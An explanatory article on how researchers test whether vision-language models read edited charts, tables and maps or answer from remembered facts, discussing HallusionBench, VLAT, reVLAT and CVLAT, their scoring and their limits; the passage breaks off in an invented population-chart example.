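# Charts, tables and documents edited to contradict known facts: do vision-language models read or recall?

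## What an edited chart, table or document tests

Vision-language models are language models that also take images as input and answer in text. People use them to read charts, tables and scanned pages, many of which contain facts that were already in the models' training data. To test whether a model reads such a page or recalls the facts, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy*, drew a bubble chart of the solar system in which bubble size represents a planet's diameter. They swapped only the sizes of Mars and Jupiter, then asked, "Which planet has the larger diameter?" The answer according to the chart is Mars, but the true answer is Jupiter, a fact that will have appeared many times in any large body of training text.

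In this example, Mars is the *shown value*, which is what the chart, table, map or document given to the model displays. Jupiter is the *remembered value*, which is what the model would answer from its training without an image. A remembered value rests on a *prior*, the model's expectation, from training, of what a value or a piece of text is likely to be. Priors vary a good deal in strength, and the one about Jupiter is strong. *Seeing is Believing* (2026), a study of how priors interfere with vision, gives the colour of a dragon fruit as a weak one, because the rind and the flesh differ and a question that mentions neither has no single expected answer. An edited picture of a dragon fruit would therefore contradict very little.

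Suppose the model answers "Jupiter". If it read the two bubbles correctly but gave the remembered value anyway, the error is a *memory override*. If it failed to extract the shown sizes, perhaps because it matched a name to the wrong bubble, the error is a *misreading*. It is also a misreading if the model cannot make out the bubbles and falls back on what it knows. Lee and colleagues point out that an ordinary accuracy score counts all of these as the same error.

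### How the model arrives at an answer

Most vision-language models have three parts, which work in this order:

1. An image encoder, a neural network for pictures, divides the image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers that describes what is in it.
2. A connector converts those lists into the form in which the language model takes in words.
3. The language model processes the converted image together with the words of the question, and produces the answer a word or part of a word at a time.

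Commercial developers mostly do not publish the details of their encoders and connectors, so this account describes the general design rather than any one product.

Knowledge of the world enters mainly at the third step. The language model has learned facts about planets, populations and election results from its training text, and its parameters hold those facts whether or not an image is present. When it picks the next word of its answer, both the information from the image and the facts from training affect the choice. The words "planet" and "diameter" in the question may be enough to make "Jupiter" likely. The answer is plain text, with nothing to show whether it came from the image or from training.

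*DatBench* (2026), an audit of vision-language tests by the company DatologyAI, warns that a model with a stronger language component can seem to read images better when it is only guessing better. This effect can hide real improvements in an encoder or a connector.

### Why a right answer on a familiar chart proves little

Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bar chart of the populations of China and South Korea. If the bars match the real figures, a model asked which country has more people answers "China" whether or not it reads the chart.

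Suppose a model that reads the chart answers correctly 95 times in 100, and a model that ignores it 90 times. A correct answer would favour reading over recall by only 95 to 90. Swapping the two bars makes South Korea the correct answer, and the model that ignores the chart might then be right only 5 times in 100. A correct answer would now favour reading by 95 to 5. The edit helps much less in interpreting wrong answers, since "China" could still come from memory overriding the chart or from misreading it.

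The simplest way to see how far recall alone can go is to withhold the image, which researchers have done for about a decade. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) describes how, in 2017, models trained on VQA, a large collection of questions about photographs, were found to answer correctly from the text of the questions alone. A rebalanced version, VQA-v2, was meant to make guessing less successful. The DatologyAI team ran 27 fairly small models on VQA-v2 without its images and found that over 70% of the questions were still answerable. That share is very large, though it pools the attempts of many models and so probably overstates what any one of them could do without images.

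Only some of the questions that the models answered without the image involve remembered facts. One that does is "How many stages are in the development of a mosquito?", where the answer is four with or without a diagram. "What color is the toilet?" has no fixed answer, but "white" is a good guess. Another question, how often the digit 2 occurs in the numbers from 1 to 30, takes only arithmetic. In *DatBench*, a large fraction of the descriptive questions in CharXiv, a collection of charts from scientific papers, were each answered correctly by at least one model that had not seen the chart. The models seem unlikely to have memorised all those charts, and an expectation about what charts usually look like would often be enough.

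Models may also have seen the test itself before. Hong, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?*, wanted to give GPT-4 and Gemini a published test of chart reading, with 53 multiple-choice questions designed for people. In a pilot, GPT-4 kept returning the published answers to certain questions, and they suspected that it had been trained on either the test or the real-world data behind it. They redrew every chart with different values. Lee and colleagues later gave both versions to 15 newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 80.1% on the original charts and 66.2% on the redrawn ones. Most models scored lower on the redrawn charts, but one of Google's open models, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, scored about five points higher. A fall in score suggests that recall had helped with the originals, but we can't tell from the two scores how much of the fall comes from override and how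 much from plain misreading.

A model can also answer correctly without reading an edited image if the question gives the edit away. *Seeing is Believing* reports that models can answer over 15% of the items in existing benchmarks correctly with no image, partly because of leading wording. For example, "What is unusual about the color of the rose in this image?" invites an answer such as black. The planet question is less leading because it would be a normal question to ask about an unedited chart.

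### Tests that resemble this one

An *edited image* is an image changed so that the correct answer to a question about it also changes. The main tests here are those in which the new answer contradicts something well known. Researchers often discuss them alongside other kinds of test that make charts or pictures harder for a model, but those measure different things.

Randomized data come closest to this kind of edit, but they don't always contradict a known fact. Hong and colleagues filled their charts with random values, adjusted some by hand so that a line chart would still have a trend, and made sure that no answer matched the published one. Lee and colleagues mention a scatterplot of made-up heights and weights. A model can't recall values for made-up people, so it can only read the plot or guess. This is why they built a separate test from widely known facts, the Counterfactual Visualization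 Literacy Assessment Test. Other researchers use "counterfactual" more loosely. In *Chartographer*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) call a chart counterfactual when its data have changed but its type, layout and question have not, whether or not anyone knew the original figures. They test whether the answer changes with the data, which makes sense for obscure charts as well as famous ones.

A misleading chart design leaves the data true but distorts how it is drawn. If two bars with values of 50 and 52 are drawn on an axis that starts at 49, the second bar is three times as tall as the first, although its value is only 4% larger. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Chart Deception*, made 800 pairs of honest and misleading charts and put the same questions to ten models. Truncated axes significantly shifted the answers of seven models, and upside-down axes shifted the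 answers of all ten. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Mirage*, use the term "trap answer" for a response that follows the visual trend against the real numbers. A model can avoid a trap answer by looking more closely at the axis, but a closer look at the planet chart only confirms that Mars is the larger bubble. Success on one of these tests is therefore poor evidence of success on the other.

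Blur, noise and stains remove information from an image without replacing it. *Losing the Plot* (Shin, Sampson and colleagues, 2025) degraded charts in ten ways. Under heavy Gaussian blur, which smoothly softens the whole picture, GPT-4o's score fell from 70 correct answers out of 100 to 45. In 16 cases it asked for clarification or commented on the image quality. Blur makes a chart harder to read but doesn't contradict what a model remembers. If a blurred chart showed the planets at their true sizes, a model could still correctly name Jupiter as the largest from memory, so relying on recall would give it an advantage.

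Other questions have no answer in the chart, such as a question about Pluto when the chart leaves Pluto out. *CHARTHAL* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,062 questions, most of which are irrelevant to the chart, ask about missing information or rest on a false premise. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 34.46%. A model should respond to such questions by pointing out the problem. A question about the swapped planets does have an answer on the chart, so a model that declines to give it has not passed.

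Pictures of odd scenes contradict common sense rather than recorded facts. In *Insight Over Sight*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) generated images such as one of a waitress signing a bill in a kitchen, where a model may expect her to be washing dishes. They found that models relied too heavily on what they knew in about 20% of queries. The waitress scene is unlikely but possible, whereas a chart on which Mars is larger than Jupiter is false. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) makes a similar distinction between strict factual knowledge and stereotypes such as the roundness of a soccer ball. Stereotypes allow a far wider range of pictures, but with facts the shown value and the remembered value are both definite, so a researcher can usually recognise either one in the model's answer.

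### Kinds of edit

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists flipping, reversing the order, masking, and editing characters, objects and colours as ways to make an image contradict the facts. For charts, tables, maps and documents, four kinds of edit cover most of the important cases. The examples below are illustrations.

| Edit | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Changed numbers | The bars for China and South Korea exchange heights | Names, colours, chart type, layout |
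| Swapped labels | The names beside two bubbles change places | Every drawn shape and its position |
| Moved regions | A state on a map moves to the opposite coast | The region's outline, name and colour |
| Altered characters | One digit in a familiar date becomes another | The typeface, the layout and all the surrounding text |

The parts that an edit leaves unchanged can still support the old answer. On a chart that lists the planets in order from the Sun, swapping the sizes of Mars and Jupiter leaves every name in its usual place, so the rest of the chart looks normal. Swapping their names instead produces the same false comparison of diameters, but it also puts Jupiter fourth from the Sun, and a model might react to that rather than to the sizes. A state moved to another part of a map keeps its outline even though its neighbours change, and a model may recognise the state from the outline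 alone.

Changing numbers is the cleanest of the four edits, provided the editor changes every copy of a value. A bar chart often gives each value twice, as the height of a bar and as a printed figure. In pilot trials, Hong and colleagues found that models relied heavily on the printed figures even when these disagreed with the bars, and removed such figures from their charts. If an editor shortens a bar but forgets the number above it, the old value is still in the image, and a model that reports it may be reading accurately. The old value can also remain in a title or caption. The Counterfactual Visualization Literacy Assessment Test changes only numerical values, so its results may not apply to changes in colour, layout or the order of events.

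Altered characters are at the other extreme, since the edit may cover only a few dozen pixels and every other word on the page still fits the original text. A model can miss the change because its encoder did not capture it, or it can produce the expected character even though the encoder did. The output is the same in both cases. Enlarging the text would make the character easier to see but would not weaken the expectation created by the surrounding words.

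## HallusionBench and the comparison of original and edited images

Most of the edits described so far appear in HallusionBench, which Guan and colleagues released in 2023 and on which model developers still report scores. It contains 346 images, 181 of them edited by hand, and 1,129 yes-or-no questions. Testers ask a model the same question about several images and check whether its answer changes when it should.

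Just over half of the questions (591) make sense only with an image, for example whether two orange circles are the same size. These questions, which Guan and colleagues call "visual dependent", cover optical illusions, geometry, posters and short sequences of video frames. The other 538 are "visual supplement" questions, which a model could in principle answer from general knowledge, such as "Is New Mexico state larger than Texas state?" All the charts, tables, maps and images of text are in this second group. Guan and colleagues asked these questions with no image, with an original image from the internet, or with an edited one.

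| | No image | Original image | Edited image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 76 | 68 | 62 | 206 |
| Tables | 43 | 43 | 69 | 155 |
| Maps | 32 | 32 | 32 | 96 |
| Text in images | 27 | 27 | 27 | 81 |
| All four | 178 | 170 | 190 | 538 |

One edited chart gives the United Kingdom the largest population in the world. An edited medal table for the 2008 Olympics cuts China's gold medals from 51 to 23, and an image of the digits of π begins with 3.1615. Another chart covers a less famous subject, British exports of bread, biscuits and cakes from 2001 to 2019. When GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model to accept images, was asked about these exports without the chart, it replied that it had no year-by-year figures.

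A *control pair* is the same question asked under two conditions so that a researcher can compare the answers. The first condition is no image for visual supplement questions and the original image for visual dependent questions. If a model says it is unsure when it has no image, Guan and colleagues count the answer as correct, because they aren't testing general knowledge. They count an unsure answer as wrong if the question comes with an image.

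### Three accuracies

Guan and colleagues report three main scores. All-question accuracy is the share of the 1,129 questions that the model answers correctly. Figure accuracy is the share of images for which it answers every question correctly. Question-pair accuracy is the share of question wordings that it answers correctly under every condition. The name "pair" is slightly misleading because there are often three conditions.

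An invented example shows how much the three can differ. A bar chart shows the heights of Everest and K2, and an edited copy swaps the two bars. Model A ignores the images and answers from memory. Model B answers correctly about the original chart but answers yes to every question about the edited one.

| Condition | Question | Correct answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image | Is Everest taller than K2? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
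| No image | Is K2 taller than Everest? | No | No | No |
| Original | Is Everest taller than K2? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Original | Is K2 taller than Everest? | No | No | No |
| Edited | Is Everest taller than K2? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Edited | Is K2 taller than Everest? | Yes | No | Yes |

Model A answers four of the six questions correctly, so its all-question accuracy is 67%. Its figure accuracy is 50% because it answers every question correctly on one of the two charts. Its question-pair accuracy is zero because it gets both questions wrong after the bars are swapped. Model B scores 83%, 50% and 50% on the same three measures.

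A model that never looks at an image can therefore reach 67% on the most lenient score. If an evaluator leaves out the questions without an image, Model A falls to 50% and Model B to 75%, although their answers are the same. Question-pair accuracy is the best of the three at showing that Model A ignores the images. Unlike figure accuracy, though, it still gives Model B credit for the K2 question, which B got right only by saying yes to two statements that can't both be true.

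### The decision tree and the swapped map

To find out why a model fails, Guan and colleagues put its two answers to a control pair through a decision tree, which labels the failure as language hallucination, visual illusion, or a mixture of the two. In this reference's terms, language hallucination is roughly memory override and visual illusion is roughly misreading.

HallusionBench pairs a map of the United States that has Delaware and Arizona swapped with the question "Among Arizona, Oklahoma, North Carolina, and Delaware, Is Delaware the farthest north?"

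1. Without a map, GPT-4V answers yes, which is correct.
2. On the edited map Arizona is the farthest north, so the correct answer is now no. GPT-4V answers yes again, which is wrong.
3. Since the map is an edited one, the next step is to compare the two answers. They are the same, and the label is language hallucination.

The label would have been visual illusion if the second answer had been wrong but different from the first, if GPT-4V had given an uncertain answer about the edited map, or if it had answered incorrectly about an unedited one.

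By contrast, LLaVA-1.5, an open model of the same period, wrongly answered no without the map and put North Carolina farthest north. With the edited map it answered yes, which is true of the real United States but wrong for that map. Because both answers are wrong and they differ, the label is "potentially mixed". The yes can't simply be recall, since the model answered no without the map. It may only reflect a tendency to agree. Over the whole test, LLaVA-1.5's share of "yes" answers was 27 percentage points higher than it should have been.

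The labels "language hallucination" and "visual illusion" cover more than cases where a model's memory overrides the image or the model misreads it. If a model is wrong without an image and right with one, the pair still counts as a language hallucination. LLaVA-1.5, for example, wrongly said that New York borders Lake Huron and then corrected itself when shown a map, so its memory did not override the image. For visual dependent questions, a wrong answer on the original image counts as a visual illusion, however the model answers on the edited one.

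### The results from 2023 and 2024

GPT-4V had the highest question-pair accuracy of the 15 models, at 31.42% when people graded the answers and 28.79% when GPT-4 graded them from the text alone. Guan and colleagues call the differences between human and GPT-4 grading negligible, but this one amounts to 12 of the 455 question wordings, and most of the other models were graded only by GPT-4. Guan and colleagues also wrongly state in their abstract that every other model scored below 16%, while their results table lists Claude 3 at 21.76%. Most of the models scored below the 15.60% achieved by random answers.

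GPT-4V scored 37.67% on HallusionBench's "hard" questions with GPT-4 grading, below the 39.06% scored by random answers. This result is hard to interpret, partly because "hard" is defined in two ways. The caption of the results table says hard questions are those with edited images, but the notes Guan and colleagues published with the data define a hard visual supplement question as one asked with any image, edited or not.

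It is also unclear what the percentage counts. There are 504 questions with edited images, yet the models' published hard scores are all multiples of 1/430, so the score seems to be the share of question groups in which every answer was right. That would help explain why random yes/no answers score 39% rather than 50%. If so, GPT-4V got 162 groups right and the random answers got 168, a difference far too small to be meaningful. GPT-4V did no better than chance on this score, but that does not mean that it answered only 37.67% of the questions about edited images correctly.

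InstructBLIP, a much weaker model overall, had the highest hard score at 45.12%. It also answered "no" too often, which may have raised its score because many of the edits turn a true statement into a false one.

Guan and colleagues conclude that models with prior knowledge about a question usually put it ahead of the image, but the decision tree labelled GPT-4V's failures visual illusion more than twice as often as language hallucination. With human grading, about 22% of the failures were language hallucination, 46% visual illusion and 32% mixed. These shares cover every category in the test, including video frames and geometry, and some questions, such as which of two lines is longer, can't be affected by knowledge of geography. The shares therefore don't show how often GPT-4V's memory overrode a chart or a document.

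The shares also vary widely between models. For Qwen-VL, less than 1% of failures were labelled language hallucination and 88% visual illusion, while BLIP2-T5 had about 40% of each. Some of this variation presumably reflects real differences between the models, but much of it could come from the decision tree's rules, which work badly with yes/no answers.

### What a wrong yes or no can show

Suppose that an edit flips the correct answer to a question, and that the model was right before the edit. Then:

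1. The new correct answer is the opposite of the old one.
2. The model's earlier answer was the old correct answer.
3. A definite wrong answer after the edit is the opposite of the new correct answer, so it is the old correct answer again, and the same as the model's earlier answer.

If the model is wrong about the edited image, it must repeat the answer it gave for the original, whatever the reason for the error. On the swapped map, GPT-4V may have seen Arizona at the top right and said yes anyway, which would be memory override. It may also have failed to notice that any state had moved, which would be misreading. Both errors are labeled language hallucination, so the last step of the tree, which compares the two answers, can't distinguish memory override from misreading as it was meant to.

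When a model answers only yes or no and is wrong about an edited chart, table or map, the label for its error depends on whether it was right without the image and whether the edit flipped the correct answer.

| Answer without the image | Effect of the edit on the correct answer | Label for a wrong answer on the edited image |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Flips it | Language hallucination |
| Right | Leaves it unchanged | Visual illusion |
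| Wrong | Flips it | Mixed |
| Wrong | Leaves it unchanged | Language hallucination |

The question writer set the values in the middle column. Among pairs where the model answers correctly on the original image, a test in which more edits change the correct answer will therefore show more language hallucination, even if the models fail for the same reasons.

One chart in HallusionBench shows that comparing answers to original and edited images may not distinguish visual illusion from memory override. Guan and colleagues swapped the values for China and the United States in a chart of countries by land area, which put China fourth. GPT-4V read this chart correctly, but when they rotated it, GPT-4V said that China was third, which is also what people commonly say about the real world. They attribute the error to visual illusion, and they may well be right, since rotation makes a chart harder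 to read without changing its data. But memory override would have produced the same answer.

#### Explanations and unsure answers

In 2023, GPT-4V usually answered in a sentence or two, which sometimes included details that a yes or no leaves out. On the edited medal table, it reported 36 gold medals for China, 19 for the United States and 23 for Russia. China has 23 in the table, and GPT-4V had given the real figure, 51, when asked without the table. The 36 is the United States' figure in the table and the 19 is Great Britain's, so GPT-4V clearly misread the table by matching numbers to the wrong rows, which a bare "yes" would not have shown.

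The same example shows how hard such answers are to grade. The question was whether China had the most gold medals, followed by the United States and then Russia. GPT-4V misread the numbers in the edited table and ranked the countries China, Russia, United States. That ranking implies "no", which was the correct answer for the edited table, but Guan and colleagues marked the response wrong because the numbers were wrong. They marked GPT-4V's response without the table right, although it began with "yes" and then contradicted itself by putting Great Britain third, ahead of Russia.

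The models' explanations need caution for another reason. When New Mexico and Texas were swapped on a map, GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5 both answered that Texas was larger and said that this was based on the map, but their saying so is not evidence that either model used the map.

Unsure answers can also be informative. When asked without a chart whether Hong Kong was the leading importer of gold, silverware and jewellery in 2018, GPT-4V gave an unsure answer, but described Hong Kong as a major hub for the trade. Given a chart that shows Switzerland in the lead, it answered that Hong Kong was. HallusionBench labels this error a visual illusion, which seems sensible if the model had no remembered answer that could override the chart. However, its description of Hong Kong suggests that it may have favoured Hong Kong already, even though it gave no definite answer.

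An unsure answer to a question *with* an image breaks the three-line argument because the model has not repeated itself, but the model may still have read the image correctly. Given a passage from Churchill's "We shall fight on the beaches" speech and asked whether the text was made in the UK, GPT-4V identified the speech and said Churchill gave it in the House of Commons, but added that it couldn't tell where the image of the text was made. The tree classifies this answer as a visual illusion, although the problem was an ambiguous question.

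Current models may say they are unsure less often when they have to choose from a list. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested seven open models on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. They added "unknown" as a third option and removed the photograph. Six models never chose "unknown", and the seventh chose it 11% of the time.

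#### Several questions about one image

Asking several yes-or-no questions about an image gives more information about a model's errors than asking one. HallusionBench includes a picture of two orange circles of equal size, taken from a famous illusion, and an edited version in which the right circle is larger. Each version comes with three questions: is the right circle the same size as the left one, is it larger, and is it smaller? For the edited picture, the correct answers are no, yes, no. A model that recalls the illusion and assumes the circles are equal would answer yes, no, no, while one that mistakes the right circle for the smaller one would answer no, no, yes. The first question alone would catch only the model that recalls the illusion, since the other answers it correctly, but the three answers together distinguish the two errors.

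This works only if misreading the image leads to a different answer than memory would give. A model that fails to detect the difference between the circles might also answer yes, no, no. The published scores don't use this pattern. Guan and colleagues classify each image as "correct", "wrong" or "inconsistent", where "inconsistent" means that only some of the answers are right. If a model assumes the circles are equal, it gets one of three answers right, so the image is classified as inconsistent even though the three answers agree with one another. With human grading, GPT-4V was inconsistent by this definition on about a third of the images.

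A more direct remedy is to ask an open question, such as which of the four states is farthest north. A wrong answer could then be Delaware, Oklahoma or North Carolina, and only Delaware would match memory. MAPWise, a later test that also uses edited maps, includes questions that need more than a yes-or-no answer. But a model could still answer "Delaware" either because memory overrode the image or because it misread the map, so a researcher would want a separate measure of reading, such as the same chart or map with neutral labels replacing the names.

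Researchers who can see a model's probabilities can learn more than its yes-or-no answers show. Lan and colleagues measured the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no". When they blacked out the object in a photograph, this margin shrank, even though many of the answers stayed at "yes". When they replaced the object with an unrelated one, six models still said that the original object was there in 27% to 63% of cases, but the margin again moved towards "no". A shrinking margin suggests that some of the change reached the language model and was outweighed. If the margin doesn't move, misreading looks more likely. However, these photographs show everyday scenes, where replacing an object seldom contradicts a known fact.

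### Scores in 2026

Qwen, Alibaba's developer of open models, lists HallusionBench scores for six large models on its 2026 page for Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5 scores highest at 71.4, followed by Kimi K2.5 at 69.8, Gemini 3 Pro at 68.6, Qwen3-VL at 66.7, GPT-5.2 at 65.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 64.1. A second Qwen page covers smaller models and gives 70.0 for Qwen3.5-27B, 63.2 for GPT-5-mini and 59.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models are no longer among the newest.

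Neither page states which accuracy the number is. It could be any of the three, or an average of them. If it were all-question accuracy as Guan and colleagues defined it, GPT-5.2 would be slightly worse than GPT-4V, which scored 67.58% with human grading in 2023. That is hard to believe. More likely, the numbers measure different things, so we can't use them to measure how much models have improved since.

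Evaluators differ on which questions to include as well as on which score to quote:

- OpenCompass' *OpenVLM Leaderboard* reports all three accuracies but skips the 178 questions without an image.
- *DreamRealm* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucination, gives all-question and figure accuracy for questions with an image. It leaves out question-pair accuracy, which is the one that a model relying on memory finds hardest.
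- EvalScope, an evaluation tool, also uses only questions with images by default. It can report each subcategory separately, and it requires a simple yes or no without an explanation.

Skipping the questions asked without an image removes the easy credit that Model A received above, but it also removes the first half of every control pair for charts, tables, maps and text, so nobody can tell from the results what the model remembered. Forbidding explanations makes grading much more reliable, but GPT-4V's misreading of the medal table would then be recorded only as a yes or no.

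### Label errors and leaked answers

Nobody appears to have published a full audit of HallusionBench's labels, but the examples printed in the paper suggest that one would find errors. One question asks whether China has the largest population, followed by India and then the United States, and the reference answer without an image is yes. India overtook China in 2023, according to United Nations estimates, so a well-informed model would now answer no and be marked wrong. Any test of what a model remembers will become outdated in this way as facts change.

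Labelling errors can distort the results of a yes/no test such as POPE. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled POPE's images and found far more errors among the "yes" labels than among the "no" labels. With the corrected labels, the number of wrong "yes" answers almost doubled for most models on one of the three subsets, and the ranking of the models changed considerably. The people who wrote HallusionBench's questions also edited its images, so its labels may have fewer errors or different kinds of errors.

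A second worry is that the answers have leaked into training data. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, place HallusionBench among the fixed, public tests for which researchers can only look for leaks afterwards, because developers train on web-scale data that outsiders can't inspect. They don't report a leak of HallusionBench itself, but its questions and answers have been online since October 2023, which is long enough for one to have happened. Memorising the text alone would not help much where an edit flips the answer, because the same question then has both "yes" and "no" as correct answers. The model would also have to recognise which version of the image it was shown, and it could do that without reading the chart if it had seen the images in training too.

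A Stanford lab has collected individual answers from 253 test subjects to the 951 questions with images in Guan and colleagues' HallusionBench, and it marks the test as not saturated. These answers are more useful than any overall score for comparing responses to original and edited images.

### Edited charts and tables in the total

Only 131 of the 951 questions with an image, about 14%, concern edited charts or tables. Suppose one model gets all 131 wrong and answers 80% of the other 820 correctly, while a second gets all 131 right and 64% of the others. Both have an all-question accuracy of 69%. They would look equal in a table of all-question scores, even though the first would be useless for reading financial reports and the second might be excellent.

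Separate scores for charts and tables would be of limited help, because each would still mix original and edited images. Of the 130 chart questions with an image, 68 use an original chart and 62 an edited one. A model that had memorized all the real figures and ignored the charts would get the 68 right. If the edits flipped every answer, it would get the other 62 wrong and score 52%, about the same as a model guessing at random.

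The edited charts therefore need a separate score, but 62 questions give only a rough estimate. At 50% accuracy, the usual 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, and the true margin is wider because several questions can share a chart.

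## Telling a misread chart from one overruled by memory

Multiple-choice questions can reveal more about a model's errors than HallusionBench's yes-or-no questions, because they can list the shown value, the remembered value and other wrong answers as separate options. The most thorough test of this kind for charts is based on a test for people.

Hong and colleagues redrew the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT), a published test from 2017. Its 53 questions cover 12 types of chart and eight tasks, such as reading a value, finding the highest or lowest value, and spotting a trend. *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for human chart readers, reports that 191 people took part in VLAT's validation. Lee and colleagues give the average human score as 65.5%. Most of the charts show real data, for example on oil prices or internet speeds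 in Asia.

### GPT-4 and Gemini on randomized charts

Hong and colleagues drew a version of VLAT with random data, keeping its chart types and tasks. Lee and colleagues call this version reVLAT. Hong and colleagues gave it to the GPT-4 and Gemini models of early 2024, asking each question 120 times, each time in a new session. They varied the order of the answer options because the order had affected answers in a pilot. VLAT lets people choose "Omit" when they don't know, but GPT-4 chose it so readily that Hong and colleagues removed the option and told the models to guess.

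GPT-4 beat the average person on only 14 of the 53 questions and Gemini on 15, and each did better than random guessing on only about half. On some questions they did far worse than guessing. When asked which country in Asia had the fastest internet, GPT-4 never chose the right one and Gemini chose it 1% of the time, while a blind guess among four options would be right 25% of the time. A model that scores zero over 120 trials must consistently favour a wrong answer, probably because it is relying on a remembered value.

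GPT-4 correctly identified the most common score in a chart of made-up taxi ratings only 6% of the time. There was no real-world fact for it to remember, but it may have been recalling the answer to VLAT's original question. When Hong and colleagues asked the question without any answer options, GPT-4 gave a correct rating in all 120 trials. It could evidently read this chart, and something about having to choose a lettered option interfered.

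Hong and colleagues also ran the whole test without the charts and compared accuracy with and without them for 49 combinations of chart type and task. The chart significantly improved accuracy in only 18 combinations for GPT-4 and 20 for Gemini. They concluded that the models relied mostly on memory. That doesn't quite follow, because a chart doesn't help a model that can't read it, whether or not the model has any stored knowledge of the subject. The runs without charts also used different models, GPT-4 Turbo and a text-only Gemini, so some of the differences in accuracy may come from the change of model.

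Their next experiment gives better evidence. For 40 of the questions, they replaced names in the charts with neutral labels such as "Country 1" and "Party A". GPT-4's average rose from 30.90% to 41.96%, and Gemini's from 38.98% to 43.13%. Random guessing would score about 32% on these questions, so GPT-4 did no better than chance when the charts showed the real names.

Three of GPT-4's results show how much the averages hide. A random guess would be right 25% of the time on each.

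| Question | Chart with real names | Chart with neutral names | Neutral names, no chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which website had the most visitors? | 1% | 58% | 29% |
| Which country had the fastest internet? | 0% | 28% | 33% |
| At which education level did Democrats have the lowest approval? | 0% | 76% | 53% |

GPT-4 scored near zero on all three with the real names, but for different reasons. It could read the website chart at least some of the time, but the real names stopped it from giving the answer. With the internet chart, neutral names only raised its score to chance, so it couldn't read the chart in either form and had been answering from memory. The question about Democrats is less clear, because GPT-4's score rose to 76%, but it already chose the right education level 53% of the time with neutral names and no chart.

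### Why a lower score on random data is ambiguous

Lee and colleagues sort answers by whether they match the chart and whether they match the real world, which gives four combinations.

| | Matches the real world | Doesn't match the real world |
|---|---|---|
| **Matches the chart** | Source ambiguity: the model may have read or recalled the answer | Visual override: the model followed the chart |
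| **Doesn't match the chart** | Factual override: the model overrode the chart from memory, or misread it | Model failure: the model misread the chart, remembered wrongly, or both |

On the chart of China's and South Korea's populations, the answer "China" counts as source ambiguity if the bars are accurate. If the bars are swapped, "South Korea" counts as visual override and "China" as factual override. The term "factual override" is a little misleading, since it also covers some misreadings.

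On a randomized chart, a right answer is usually good evidence that the model read the chart, but a wrong answer could mean either that memory overruled the chart or that the model misread it. A fall in score from VLAT to reVLAT may also have little to do with memory, because the new charts may be harder. Hong and colleagues took their human scores from the original VLAT, so we don't know whether people would find the redrawn charts harder too.

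Lee and colleagues then gave VLAT and reVLAT to 15 newer models, restoring the Omit option and again using 120 orderings of the options. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored highest on both, with 99.73% on VLAT and 93.29% on reVLAT, a difference of about three and a half questions. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 94.87% to 88.52%. Gemma-4-26B-A4B did better on reVLAT, which is hard to explain if the tests differ only in whether memory helps. xAI's Grok-4.20 hardly changed (37.89% and 37.66%), so it would be among the least reliant on memory of the 15 if a fall in score measured that reliance.

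The claim that models lack basic chart-reading skill is out of date. In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, a follow-up by members of Hong's team, Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made another set of new charts and questions modelled on VLAT. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 79.94%, GPT-5.2 Pro 91.12% and Gemini 3 Flash 93.68%, and all three beat the average person on at least 40 of the 53 questions. Claude Opus 4.5 got 29 questions right every time, but it was wrong every time about one value in a stacked bar chart. Without a run that removed the chart or the names, we can't tell whether it kept misreading the chart or kept answering from memory.

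### How the counterfactual test works

Lee and colleagues published their Counterfactual Visualization Literacy Assessment Test, or CVLAT, in June 2026. Its 48 questions cover subjects such as economic indicators, political demographics and natural phenomena. Lee and colleagues left out VLAT's questions about finding clusters and outliers, because these depend on visual patterns and few people or models could answer them from memory.

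Each question has three to five options, including the value shown in the chart, the real-world value, and Omit. The four- and five-option questions also have distractors that match neither value. In the prompt, Lee and colleagues describe the model as an assistant for analysing data visualizations and ask for a single letter, or Omit if it is unsure. They don't specify whether the model should follow the chart or its own knowledge, though they also tried prompts that do. With 120 orderings per question, each model gives 5,760 answers.

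Two controls use the same questions:

- The anonymized chart keeps the edited data but has neutral placeholders for the axis labels and category names. A model has nothing to recall, so its score should show how well it can read the chart.
- The question-only control removes the chart and asks the model to answer from its knowledge of the real world. This shows whether it has a remembered value that could compete with the chart.

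An earlier test, *VLind-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), used generated pictures such as the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. A model's answer about a picture counted only if the model had first passed three controls: it had to identify the real fact, recognise the main object, and answer according to the false scene when a text described it.

CVLAT doesn't discard questions in this way. It uses the controls to adjust the scores, after a correction for lucky guesses. For each question and each option of interest, let S be the share of answers that chose that option, W the share that chose any of the distractors, and D the number of distractors. Then:

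corrected rate = S − W/D, or zero if the result is negative

This assumes that a model guessing blindly would choose all the options about equally often, so W/D estimates how often it would pick the right one by luck. On the edited chart, neither the shown value nor the real-world value is a distractor. That leaves only Omit on a three-option question, so the formula appears to count Omit as a distractor. Each control has only one target, and all the other options are distractors.

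Lee and colleagues then calculate three numbers for the question:

- visualization fidelity score = corrected rate for the shown value ÷ corrected rate for the same option on the anonymized chart
- factual alignment score = corrected rate for the real-world value ÷ corrected rate for it without the chart
- reliance index = (fidelity score − alignment score) ÷ (fidelity score + alignment score)

They add a millionth to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The index runs from −1, for a model that always follows its memory, to +1, for one that always follows the chart. A model's overall index is the average over the 48 questions.

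In an invented example, a bar chart shows the populations of four countries, with the bars for India and Australia swapped. The question is which country has the most people, and the options are Australia, India, Kenya, Canada and Omit.

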